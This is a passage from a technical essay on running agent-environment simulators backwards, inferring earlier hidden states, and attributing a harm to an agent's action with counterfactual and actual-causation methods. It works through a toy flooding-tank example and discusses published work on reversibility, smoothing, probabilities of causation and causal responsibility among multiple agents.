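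A large C⁻ is also weak evidence that a tester needs more records. A tester with a complete log can read earlier outcomes from it and needs no retrodictive state, although the log takes more storage as the run gets longer. The reverse machine is useful when the log is missing or starts too late, but it gives only probabilities. Suppose a tester begins watching the tank during a flood and first sees "still flooded". The previous display was equally likely to have been "new flood" or "still flooded", and the tester can't determine which from later displays but could from a log entry.

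Nor does the need for different states mean that a saved predictive state is useless for investigating the past. It is a summary of the past, so it gives C⁺ bits of information about it, whereas all later outcomes together give only E bits, which is never more. Suppose a tester wants to know what the tank's display showed just before a certain moment:

| What the tester has | Remaining uncertainty about that display |
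|---|---|
| Only the probabilities | 1.5 bits |
| All later displays | 1 bit |
| The predictive state, saved at that moment | 0.5 bits |
| The saved predictive state and all later displays | 0.5 bits |
| The log | 0 bits |

The saved state shows whether the tank was wet or dry, so the only open question is whether a flood was new. Later displays don't help answer that question. Ellison and colleagues point out in the 2011 paper that, for every process of this kind, once an observer knows the predictive state, the retrodictive state gives no further information about the previous outcome.

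The predictive states are not enough when nobody saved the state at the time and the tester has to work back from later outcomes. A model with the smallest possible memory for prediction may not provide the memory this task needs. This is true even when C⁺ and C⁻ are equal, as in the binary sequence where 1 always follows 0. Since a tester can calculate the reverse machine from the forward one, the tester may need only extra computation and a different set of states, not new data from the environment.

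That remedy can't recover facts that leave no trace in the outcomes, such as whether the pump or the open valve flooded the original tank.

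## Can a simulator be run backwards from a bad outcome?

The results on prediction and retrodiction concern processes that run by themselves. When a tester starts from a flooded tank or a crashed robot, an agent has acted at every step of the run, and those actions can make it impossible to work backwards one step at a time.

A **hidden Markov model** is a process without actions, whose hidden states change at random and emit outcomes. A tester can always reverse one by applying Bayes' rule to each transition, as in the calculation of the reverse ε-machine. Ellison and colleagues do this for stationary processes, and Rosas and colleagues show that it also works when the probabilities change from step to step. In both cases, once the tester knows the later state, nothing that happened after it gives any more information about the earlier one.

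In a transducer, the chance of being in each state also depends on what the agent did earlier. Suppose the tank is flooded after the second step, the valve was shut in that step, and nobody checked the alarm in between. The chance that the tank had already flooded in the first step is

- 0.37 / 0.433, or about 0.85, if the valve was open in the first step
- 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.53, if it was shut.

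The later state and the second step's action are the same in both cases. A rule that uses only these two facts can't give both answers, because going back one step also requires an earlier action.

### The condition for going back one step at a time

Rosas and colleagues call a transducer **reversible** if a second set of probabilities, κᴿ(y, s | a, s′), generates the same runs from the last step to the first. It takes the later state s′ and the action a, and gives the chance of the outcome y and the earlier state s. Multiplying along the run must give

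p(y₀, …, yₜ, s₀, …, sₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ) × κᴿ(yₜ, sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁) × … × κᴿ(y₀, s₀ | a₀, s₁)

The first factor is the probability of the final state, which may depend on every action. A tester who already knows the run ended in a flood can start from that state and use only the remaining factors.

Their Theorem 4 gives the exact condition. A transducer is reversible if and only if, at every step,

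p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, all actions) = p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

Only earlier actions can break this condition, because later ones can't affect states that have already occurred. Outcomes can't break it either, because the outcome of a step depends only on the action taken and the states before and after it.

When the condition holds, the reverse probabilities are

κᴿ(y, s | a, s′) = κ(y, s′ | a, s) × p(sₜ = s | aₜ = a) / p(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | aₜ = a)

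This is Bayes' rule again, with the action of one step in place of the whole sequence. To apply the formula to the tank, a tester must assume how the agent behaved earlier. If the tester assumes that the agent set the valve in the first step by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a flood in that step is 0.235. The formula gives 0.235 / 0.3115, or about 0.75, for the chance that the tank had already flooded. This is wrong in either case, because the correct chance is 0.85 if the valve was open and 0.53 if it was shut.

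The error also changes the interface. If a tester uses the figure of 0.75 to generate runs backwards for a valve that was open and then shut, the alarm sounds in the first step with probability 0.33 instead of 0.37.

The same forward simulator works for every agent, but a reverse rule that leaves out the earlier actions fits only one agent's habits. Barnett and Crutchfield point out that different inputs can drive the same transducer into different long-run distributions over its states, so a different agent would need a different reverse rule.

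### An action that fixes an earlier outcome

The delay channel, another of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, repeats each action one step late. Its transducer stores the previous action as its state. At each step it outputs the stored action and replaces it with the new one.

A tester running the simulator backwards starts each step with the later state and that step's action. The channel has just stored that action as its state, so the two are identical and give no information about the earlier state. But the step's outcome was the action the agent took one step earlier. The tester must produce that outcome now, but will receive the earlier action only at the next step back. If the agent chose its actions by tossing a fair coin, the tester can only guess, with one bit of uncertainty each time.

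In the reversed order, an action determines an outcome that has already appeared. A transducer can't do this, because its outcomes can't depend on actions it hasn't received yet. Rosas and colleagues use the example to show how reversal can break this rule. The violation disappears only if the actions are perfectly predictable.

Barnett and Crutchfield note that when outcomes depend on a fixed number of future inputs, delaying each output by that many steps solves the problem. A delay of one step is enough for the reversed delay channel, but no fixed delay is enough for the tank. Suppose the tank is flooded after ten steps and the valve was shut in steps two to ten. The chance that the tank had already flooded by the end of step nine still depends on the action in step one, and is 0.94 if the valve was shut then and 0.96 if it was open.

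### Simulators that do run backwards

A transducer with no memory is always reversible. A transducer is also reversible if the later state and the action together determine the earlier state, because the earlier actions then provide no further information about that state. Rosas and colleagues call this second kind *action-counifilar*. Their example is a robot that can move the top card of a deck to the back or the back card to the top. Anyone who knows the present order and the last move can work out the previous order.

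Rosas and colleagues conclude that if this kind of transducer has finitely many states and accepts every action in every state, the current state and the action also determine the next state. With n states, each later state has at most one possible predecessor for a given action, so there are at most n transitions. Each earlier state needs at least one transition, so each has exactly one. Chance may affect the starting state and the outcomes, but not how the state changes, and no action can lead from two different states to the same one. This excludes a tank that floods by chance. It also excludes permanent damage, because a flooded tank may have been either dry or flooded one step earlier.

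Reversibility also depends on the starting probabilities. Rosas and colleagues say that their other card robot, which can shuffle the deck or move the top card to the back, can't be run backwards. For the simulator that tracks every card, this is true if the deck starts in a known order. A tester going back past a shuffle can then be certain of the earlier order if the robot had only moved cards until that point, but not if it had already shuffled. If the deck starts in a random order, however, every order remains equally likely whatever the robot does, so earlier actions make no difference and the condition holds.

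A tester can make the tank reversible by replacing the single "flooded" state with a count of the steps for which the alarm has sounded. If the count is four, it must have been three one step earlier. If it is one, the tank must have been dry one step earlier. The interface is unchanged, but after ten steps the simulator needs eleven states instead of two.

The same approach works for every interface. Funes, the transducer that stores the complete history, goes back a step by deleting its last entry. Rosas and colleagues write in places as if some interfaces had no reversible simulator, but Funes always satisfies their condition. (The counting argument doesn't apply to Funes or to the tank with a counter, because their states have no fixed number.)

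Recording the cause of a flood does not make the tank reversible. Suppose the valve is open in the second step of the four-state tank, and the state afterwards is "flooded by the valve alone". The chance that the flood happened in the first step is 0.61 if the valve was open then and zero if it was shut. The tank with a counter is reversible but doesn't record the cause.

### Keeping the actions

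A tester can also leave the simulator as it is and keep a log of the actions. In an appendix, Rosas and colleagues show that any transducer can run backwards with the whole action sequence. The probability for each step back is then

p(sₖ | sₖ₊₁, a₀, …, aₜ) × p(yₖ | sₖ, sₖ₊₁, aₖ)

The first factor uses the complete log, and the second needs only the action of that step.

The calculation takes two passes. The tester first goes forwards through the logged actions and works out the chance of each state after each step. The tester then goes backwards and applies Bayes' rule with these chances. Suppose the log for the tank reads "open, shut, shut" and the tank is flooded at the end:

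| Step | Valve | Chance that the tank is flooded after the step | If so, chance that it was already flooded before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | 0.370 | 0 |
| 2 | Shut | 0.433 | 0.855 |
| 3 | Shut | 0.490 | 0.884 |

The chance that the flood began in the first step is 0.884 × 0.855, or about 0.76. The other two steps share the rest almost equally.

The tank was irreversible only because the tester didn't know the earlier actions, so logging them solves the problem. Logging the valve takes one bit per step.

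### When the agent reacts to what it observes

These calculations treat the actions as fixed in advance. A real agent usually chooses an action after seeing earlier outcomes, so its actions are evidence about those outcomes.

Suppose the log reads "open, shut" and the tank is flooded at the end. If somebody fixed the actions in advance, the chance that it flooded in the first step is 0.85. If the agent shuts the valve only after hearing the alarm, the "shut" entry shows that the alarm had sounded, so the tank certainly flooded in the first step. If the agent shuts the valve only when it hears no alarm, the same log and flooded tank mean that the flood certainly happened in the second step. A tester who has only the actions can't choose between 0.85, 1 and 0 without knowing how the agent makes decisions.

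Keeping the outcomes as well solves this problem. The probability of a complete run is the product of the simulator's probabilities and the agent's probabilities of choosing each action given the earlier actions and outcomes. Once the tester fixes all the actions and outcomes, the agent's probabilities are the same for every sequence of hidden states. They cancel when the tester compares those sequences, so the tester doesn't need to know how the agent chose its actions.

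The cancellation requires that the agent's choices depend on the recorded history and not directly on the hidden states. Rosas and colleagues make this assumption when they derive the rule for updating beliefs. The assumption can fail if the agent saw something that the log omits. If an agent stopped because of a warning that is missing from the log, its decision to stop is evidence about the hidden state, but the calculation leaves out that evidence.

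### Inferring the state at the start

In the tank, a tester can read from a complete log when the alarm began. In other environments, the states are only partly observable, so a tester has to infer them even with a complete log. Rosas and colleagues define the **retrodictive belief** as the probability of each starting state, given all the actions and outcomes so far.

Suppose one tank in five is already flooded when the run begins, and the alarm sounds in the first step with the valve open. A dry start followed by a flood has probability 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.296, and a flooded start has probability 0.2. The retrodictive belief that the tank started flooded is therefore 0.2 / 0.496, or about 0.40. With the valve shut, it would be 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71, because a pump failure would be the only other explanation for the alarm.

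To update this belief as the run continues, a tester also needs to know how the current state is related to the starting state, because new outcomes depend on the current state. Rosas and colleagues therefore use a matrix ρ with a row for every possible current state and a column for every possible starting state. Each entry is the probability of that pair, given the log. At the beginning the two states are the same, so the starting probabilities lie on the diagonal and all other entries are zero.

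After action a and outcome y, the new matrix is

T(y | a) ρ / (the sum of all entries of T(y | a) ρ)

where T(y | a) contains the transducer's probabilities κ(y, s′ | a, s), with a row for each s′ and a column for each s. Adding up each row of the new matrix gives the belief about the current state, and adding up each column gives the retrodictive belief. For the tank that may have started flooded, the matrix changes as follows when the alarm sounds with the valve open:

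| Current state | Started dry: before the step | Started flooded: before the step | Started dry: after the alarm | Started flooded: after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flooded | 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Later alarms leave these numbers unchanged, because a flooded tank behaves the same however it started.

The number of entries in the matrix is the square of the number of states, regardless of the length of the run. The two-state tank needs four entries, and the four-state tank needs sixteen. A simulator that tracks the order of thirteen cards would need about 4 × 10¹⁹.

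The matrix also covers only one starting point, which the tester has to choose in advance. After a hundred steps, it gives probabilities for the state at the start of the run but not for the state after step 60. To get those, the tester would have to start another matrix at step 60, with the belief at that moment on its diagonal, or go through the log again later.

Rosas and colleagues also give a rule for moving the starting point one step earlier. It works even for irreversible transducers, but it assumes that the new starting state is unrelated to the agent's later actions. This assumption may be false if the agent was already reacting to outcomes from before the log begins.

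### Smoothing

Engineers have long worked on inferring earlier hidden states from a whole record of observations, which they call **smoothing**. *Numerically Robust Fixed-Point Smoothing Without State Augmentation* (Krämer, 2024) compares several methods for linear systems with Gaussian noise, which engineers use in tracking and navigation.

*Fixed-interval* smoothing infers the state at every step. A forward pass stores a rule at each step for inferring the earlier state from the later one, and a backward pass applies these rules from the end of the run. Each rule depends on the observations up to that point, much as each step back through the tank depends on the earlier valve settings. The two-pass calculation for the tank is an example of smoothing in which the tester observed only the final state. Storing a rule for every step makes memory use grow with the length of the run.

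*Fixed-point* smoothing infers only the initial state and needs a constant amount of memory. One established method tracks the current and initial states as a pair, the same idea as the matrix of Rosas and colleagues. In a Gaussian system, this doubles the number of variables, so the calculation takes about eight times as long and uses four times as much memory. Krämer's algorithm avoids the doubling by updating a rule that gives the distribution of the initial state for any current state.

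For a simulator with n states, the forward pass stores n probabilities per step, while the matrix has n² entries in total, so the matrix saves memory only when the run has more steps than the simulator has states. With a complete log, a tester can also recalculate the forward pass after a failure and then ask about any step.

### What the answers depend on

All of these methods give only probabilities for possible pasts, and those probabilities depend on a prior for the starting state. The 0.40 probability that the tank started flooded assumes that one tank in five starts that way. If only one in a hundred does, the probability given the same alarm and open valve is below 0.03.

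Rosas and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces the interface exactly, and they leave approximate simulators to future work. But even an exact interface doesn't guarantee correct conclusions about hidden states. For example, the interface stays the same if the four-state tank is changed so that the pump never fails while the valve is open, and an open valve floods a dry tank with probability 0.37. If the tank floods in the first step with the valve open, the changed simulator assigns probability 1 to the valve alone, whereas the original assigns 0.73. The agent's observations can't show which simulator is right, so the tester needs other evidence about the pump.

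*AI in a vat* contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether reverse models help people diagnose failures. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on an agent's logged experience in reverse order to estimate an earlier state from a later state and the action between them. The agent's task was to make coffee from fictional recipes in a small grid world. The researchers then removed, moved or obstructed objects to make the agent fail.

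All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it, from sixteen possible combinations. Those who saw the generated images took about as long as the others but were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent.

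The result suggests that such images can help people find what has changed in an environment. But the images showed a state in which the agent would have succeeded, not the actual earlier state of the failed run. The other participants received no alternative explanation, and each agent had trained in a single fixed layout, so a picture of that layout might have helped just as much. The network also estimates earlier states from later states and actions, without knowing the earlier actions. In an environment like the tank, its estimates would therefore reflect what the agent usually did during training, as did the figure of 0.75, which was wrong for both valve settings.

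## What must be known to say that the agent's action caused the harm?

To find out whether the agent's action caused a flood, a tester has to compare the actual run with an imagined one in which the agent acts differently and everything outside its influence stays the same. If the pump failed for reasons outside the agent's influence, it must also fail in the imagined run. Working backwards from the flood isn't enough, because it only shows which earlier states were likely.

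One way to do this is with a **structural causal model**, which consists of random draws that nothing else in the model affects and fixed rules that calculate every other variable from the draws and other variables. The tank's first step needs one draw for the pump, one for whether an open valve would flood the tank, and a rule that uses these draws and the valve setting to determine whether the tank floods. To study a different action, the tester replaces the agent's choice with a fixed value, such as "shut", and leaves the draws and the other rules unchanged.

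### Infer, change, recompute

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides the calculation of a counterfactual into three steps, called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the random draws of this run from what is known about it.
2. Change the action.
3. Recompute the outcome from the inferred draws and the new action.

Suppose the log shows that the valve was open in the first step and that the alarm sounded. Four combinations of draws are possible before the run, and the flood rules out one of them:

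| Pump | Would an open valve flood the tank? | Chance before the run | Chance given the open valve and the flood | Outcome with the valve shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | No | 0.63 | 0 | Dry |
| Holds | Yes | 0.27 | 0.73 | Dry |
| Fails | No | 0.07 | 0.19 | Flooded |
| Fails | Yes | 0.03 | 0.08 | Flooded |

The tank would have stayed dry only in the second row, so the chance that opening the valve made the difference is 0.27 / 0.37, or about 0.73.

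Rerunning the simulator with the valve shut would give a different number, because a dry tank with a shut valve stays dry 90 per cent of the time. That general rate leaves out the evidence from this run, in which observing the flood raises the chance that the pump failed from 0.10 to 0.27.

Inferring the draws is usually the hardest of the three steps. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* points out that this inference requires solving the model in reverse, and that draws that were independent beforehand usually become dependent once the outcome is known. In the tank, the state of the pump initially gives no information about the valve. But after a flood, if the valve was harmless, the pump must have failed.

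The answer also depends on what the records contain. Suppose the tester knows only that the tank flooded in the first step and that this agent opens the valve half the time. The chance of a flood is then 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.235. The chance that the agent opened the valve and the valve alone flooded the tank is 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135.

| What the tester knows about the flood | Chance that opening the valve made the difference |
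|---|---|
| Only the agent's habits | 0.135 / 0.235 = 0.57 |
| That the valve was open | 0.27 / 0.37 = 0.73 |
| That the valve was open, and both random draws | 0 or 1 |

The 0.57 would be 0.71 for an agent that opens the valve nine times in ten, even with the same run and tank. Logging the action removes this dependence on how often the agent opens the valve, and logging the draws removes the remaining uncertainty.

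In longer runs, the tester may need draws that had no effect at the time. Suppose the tank flooded in the first step with the valve open, and the agent shut the valve for the second. The tester wants to know whether the tank would have been dry after two steps if the valve had been shut throughout. That depends partly on whether the pump would have held in the second step, which made no difference in the actual run because the tank had already flooded. Without the draws, the tester can only calculate a chance of 0.73 × 0.90, or about 0.66. If the simulator saves time by skipping the pump once the tank has flooded, it never makes the second draw, so the tester can't answer the question even with a complete log of the simulator's draws.

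### When the valve and the pump both flood the tank

The calculation so far uses the **but-for test** from law, under which an action caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without the action. The test gives a strange result when the pump fails and the open valve would also have flooded the tank. Shutting the valve alone would not have prevented the flood, and nor would repairing the pump alone, so neither the open valve nor the failed pump counts as a cause.

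Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the same problem with a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. Halpern and Pearl's definitions keep the but-for test but allow other variables to be held fixed while applying it. Their original version, from 2001, allows these variables to be fixed at values they did not actually have. If the tester sets the pump to "working", the valve makes the difference, so opening the valve is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the pump failure. The definition also requires that the harm still occur when the tester changes the other variables but leaves the suspected cause as it was.

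That version turned out to be too generous. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005. Halpern's modified version of 2015 allows the tester to hold other variables only at the values they actually had. An event, or a combination of events, is then an **actual cause** of the harm if

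- it occurred, and so did the harm
- for some set of other variables (possibly none), the harm would not have occurred if those variables had kept their actual values and the event had been different
- no smaller part of the combination meets these two conditions.

In the case where the valve and the pump both flooded the tank, the actual cause is the combination "valve open and pump failing", and each of the two is only part of a cause.

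Holding variables at their actual values matters most when one event causes an outcome before another can. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw is a cause and Billy's isn't.

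The tank has an equivalent case. The valve floods it in the first step, and the pump fails in the second. If the valve had been shut, the pump failure would have flooded the tank anyway. But in the actual run the tank was already flooded when the pump failed, so the failure didn't flood a dry tank. If the tester holds that fact fixed, shutting the valve leaves the tank dry, which makes the valve the cause. The tester can reach this answer only if the model has a variable for whether the pump failure flooded a dry tank in the second step.

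The choice of variables can change the answer for the same events. Halpern adds three yes-or-no variables to the forest fire example: lightning alone caused it, the match alone caused it, or both did. These correspond to the three flooded states of the four-state tank. Suppose both valve and pump flooded the tank. The tester holds "valve alone" and "pump alone" at their actual value of "no" and shuts the valve. "Both" then also becomes "no", so the model has no flood, and opening the valve is a cause in its own right. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because adding these variables implies that the tester cares how the flood happened and not only whether it did. He also concedes that there is no convincing way to prove a definition of causation right, only to show that it is useful.

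A tester therefore has to decide what the diagnosis is for. The but-for test is enough to find out whether a different action would have prevented this flood. But a tester looking for dangerous behavior would be wrong to clear an agent just because the pump happened to fail at the same moment.

### Two tanks with the same interface

The 0.73 depends on the assumption that a pump and a valve flood the tank independently, which the agent's observations can't confirm. Suppose somebody rebuilds the simulator with a single random number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An open valve floods the tank if U is below 0.37, and a shut valve floods it if U is above 0.9. The chance of a flood is still 0.37 with the valve open and 0.10 with it shut. If the simulator draws a new U at each step and floods remain permanent, the interface is identical to the original.

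If the valve was open and the tank flooded, U must have been below 0.37. That means U was not above 0.9, so the tank would have stayed dry with the valve shut. The chance that the agent's action made the difference has risen from 0.73 to 1.

The two simulators differ in how they combine the outcomes of the two possible actions:

| Would the tank flood with the valve open? | Would it flood with the valve shut? | Pump and valve | Single number U |
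|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.10 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| No | No | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In both columns, the rows with a flood when the valve is open add up to 0.37, and those with a flood when it is shut add up to 0.10. An experiment can measure these totals but not the individual rows, because the agent either opens the valve or keeps it shut, and nobody sees both outcomes for the same draws. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) makes the same point using a hidden variable that sets how an effect depends on its cause. Different distributions of that variable can match all the observational and experimental results and still imply different counterfactuals.

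The problem extends beyond tanks. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observations alone don't determine the effects of interventions or counterfactuals. In the tank, even a complete set of experiments on the valve doesn't determine the counterfactual.

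Compression that preserves only the interface therefore doesn't preserve information about causes. Merging the flooded states produces a two-state simulator compatible with both columns of the table, so a tester who has only that simulator can't tell which column describes the original tank.

Logging the random draws doesn't help unless we also know the rule that used them. Suppose the log shows that the valve was open and that U was 0.05. If the tank floods with the valve shut when U is above 0.9, the agent's action made the difference. If it floods with the valve shut when U is below 0.1, it would have flooded anyway. Both rules give the same interface and produce the same log.

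### How much the interface does determine

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proposes measuring how many extra bits someone who already knows the results of all interventions needs to specify counterfactuals. In the tank's first step, the only missing number is q, the chance of a draw that floods the tank whether the valve is open or shut. Once q is known, subtraction gives the rest of the table.

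The chance that opening the valve made the difference is then (0.37 − q) / 0.37. Since q is part of the 0.10 chance of a flood with the valve shut, it lies between 0 and 0.10, so this chance lies between 0.27 / 0.37 = 0.73 and 1. The pump-and-valve tank and the tank with the single number U are at the two ends of that range.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive this result for any cause and effect that either occur or don't. They define the **probability of necessity** (PN) as the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Write p for the chance of the effect with the cause and p′ for its chance without it. If nothing influences both the cause and the effect, then

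max(0, p − p′) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − p′) / p.

These bounds cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. The lower bound equals 1 − p′/p whenever the cause raises the chance of the effect, so PN exceeds one half if the cause more than doubles that chance. Courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility. Opening the valve multiplies the chance of a flood by 3.7, so the open valve is more likely than not to blame for a flood, whichever simulator is right. If opening the valve had raised the chance only from 0.10 to 0.15, the bounds would be 0.33 and 1, and the interface would not determine whether the valve was more likely than not to blame.

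The condition that nothing influences both cause and effect can fail when people or agents choose for reasons that the tester can't see. Tian and Pearl give an invented example. In a randomized experiment, 16 in 1,000 people die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. When people choose for themselves, half take the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of the others. From the experiment alone, the drug seems to have been necessary for only an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. But if nobody took the drug, 14 in 1,000 of the whole population would die. The people who avoid it by choice account for all of these deaths, because 28 in 1,000 of half the population is 14 in 1,000 of the whole. So everyone who chose the drug and died would have survived without it, and PN is 1.

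Comparing actions the agent chooses with actions the tester imposes could narrow the bounds in the same way, but only if the agent reacts to something relevant that the log omits. The comparison adds nothing to the interface if the agent's choices depend only on the recorded history and its own randomness.

The bounds narrow to a single value if the tester can assume **monotonicity**, meaning that the action never prevents the harm. PN then equals the lower bound, which is 0.73 for the tank. In the table, monotonicity rules out the row in which the tank floods only with the valve shut. The assumption is reasonable there because opening a valve doesn't repair a pump. It would be less safe for an agent that restarts a server, since a restart can cause one outage and prevent another. In either case, justifying the assumption requires knowledge of how the system works, which the interface doesn't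 contain. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to exclude some counterfactual distributions, which tightens the bounds.

### Environments that differ only in their counterfactuals

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) examines what two environments must have in common for the same counterfactuals to hold in both. A **POMDP** (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its environment's state. Armstrong calls two POMDPs equivalent if no agent can tell them apart, which means they have the same interface. They are **counterfactually equivalent** if several agents that face the same random draws, but may act differently, couldn't tell them apart even by comparing observations.

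In Armstrong's example, an agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leads to either of two results with equal probability. In one environment, a separate coin toss decides the result of each action. In another, a single toss decides both, so heads gives the first result for either action and tails gives the second. A single agent sees a fair coin toss in both environments. But if two agents share tosses and choose different actions, their results sometimes disagree in the first environment and always match in the second.

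The two tanks differ in the same way. Suppose two agents get the same draws, and one opens the valve while the other keeps it shut. The probability that both see a flood is 0.10 in the pump-and-valve tank and zero in the tank with the single number U.

To define shared draws, Armstrong uses a list that gives the next state for every state, action and time step, including those that don't occur in the run. Armstrong's formula draws each entry independently. For the two-state tank, the results of opening and shutting the valve are therefore independent, so the probability that both would flood it is 0.37 × 0.10 = 0.037. The same interface then gives a third answer, 0.90, for the chance that the open valve made the difference. This equals the chance that a fresh run with the valve shut stays dry. To get 0.73 in Armstrong's framework, the modeller has to include the pump's condition in the state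 before the agent acts, so that it is the same for both actions.

Armstrong proves that, for any fixed number of steps, every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent to one in which all the randomness is in the starting state. The construction makes the whole list part of the starting state. This can create far more states than necessary. For the small example with one choice, it produces about 488 million states, although eight are enough.

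Counterfactual equivalence is a stricter standard for compression than an unchanged interface. It preserves the answers to but-for questions about the agent's actions, but not everything a tester might want to know. Suppose a model tank floods when U is below 0.37 if the valve is open, and when U is below 0.1 if the valve is shut. This model gives the same chances as the pump and valve in every row of the table, and it correctly shows how often shutting the valve would have prevented a flood. But it has no pump, so a tester can't use it to find out whether repairing the pump would have helped.

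### More than two outcomes

Monotonicity is defined for outcomes that either occur or don't, but a simulator may have thousands of possible next states. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show what can go wrong and propose a replacement. In their example, one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The simulator divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, then draws a random number in the range and chooses the outcome whose interval contains it.

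Suppose the first action led to outcome 2. Under the second action, the same number would have given outcome 3 if the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, or outcome 4 if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The order doesn't affect the outcomes' probabilities, so no experiment can reveal it. The switch to outcome 3 is also odd, because the second action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

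Oberst and Sontag rule out such cases with an assumption called **counterfactual stability**. If outcome i occurred, a different action could have led to outcome j only if that action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In the example, the second action multiplies the probabilities of the four outcomes by 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so outcome 2 could have changed only to outcome 4.

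This excludes some answers but doesn't give the probabilities of those that remain. For that, they use the **Gumbel-max** mechanism. For each outcome j, the simulator draws a number gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It then selects the outcome with the largest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ.

This reproduces the probabilities pⱼ exactly. To calculate a counterfactual, the tester samples sets of g values that would have produced the actual outcome, substitutes the probabilities for the other action, and finds the largest value again. In the example, the outcome stays at 2 with probability 0.77 and changes to 4 with probability 0.23. With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so the method gives 0.73 for the tank.

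Oberst and Sontag tried the method on a simulation of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They generated 1,000 patient histories under a good treatment policy and hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status. They then learned a simulator and a new treatment policy from the remaining data. The new policy scored better than the original under standard evaluation methods, although it was much worse. The average over counterfactual histories was just as misleading.

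Individual histories were more informative. In about a tenth of them, the patient died but the learned model predicted that they would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one such patient and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no glucose variable. The counterfactual was wrong, but it led a reviewer to check the patient's full record, which exposed the flaw because it still included glucose.

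The Gumbel-max mechanism is also only one of many that fit the same transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead calculates bounds on counterfactual probabilities over all compatible causal models. Without further assumptions, these bounds are often very wide, sometimes spanning the whole range from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty compounds over successive steps, so the paper adds two assumptions to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the transition probabilities are uncertain, as they usually are for a simulator learned from data. The tank's probabilities, by contrast, are known exactly.

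### Several agents and many actions

In most failed runs, the agent took many actions, and changing one would have changed later ones. Several agents may also have been involved. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) covers this case using a **decentralised POMDP**, which has several agents, each with its own observations. It builds on *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), which treats a single-agent POMDP as a structural causal model. Every state, observation and action is the output of a fixed rule applied to earlier variables and a random draw. Each agent also has an **information state**, which contains whatever it uses to choose its next action. The tester can then change one action, keep the same draws, and recalculate how every agent would have reacted.

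These reactions cause problems for the existing definitions. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have poisoned it an hour later if it had still been clean. The victim survives only if the tester changes both decisions. The but-for test, extended to combinations of actions, therefore identifies the cause of death as poisoning the water the first time together with not poisoning it the second time. Counting the second decision as a cause is odd, since the assassin did nothing then.

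Halpern's modified definition handles this case by holding the second decision fixed, but it has trouble with another case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the tester holds the assassin's choice of wine fixed, moving the antidote to the wine would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

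Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition starts from a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in the set is part of the actual cause if its agent would have had the same information state in the changed run. Otherwise, the action is only a **contingency**, a further change needed to prevent the outcome. In the first story, the first poisoning is therefore the cause of death, and the second decision is a contingency. In the second story, only the assassin's action is a cause.

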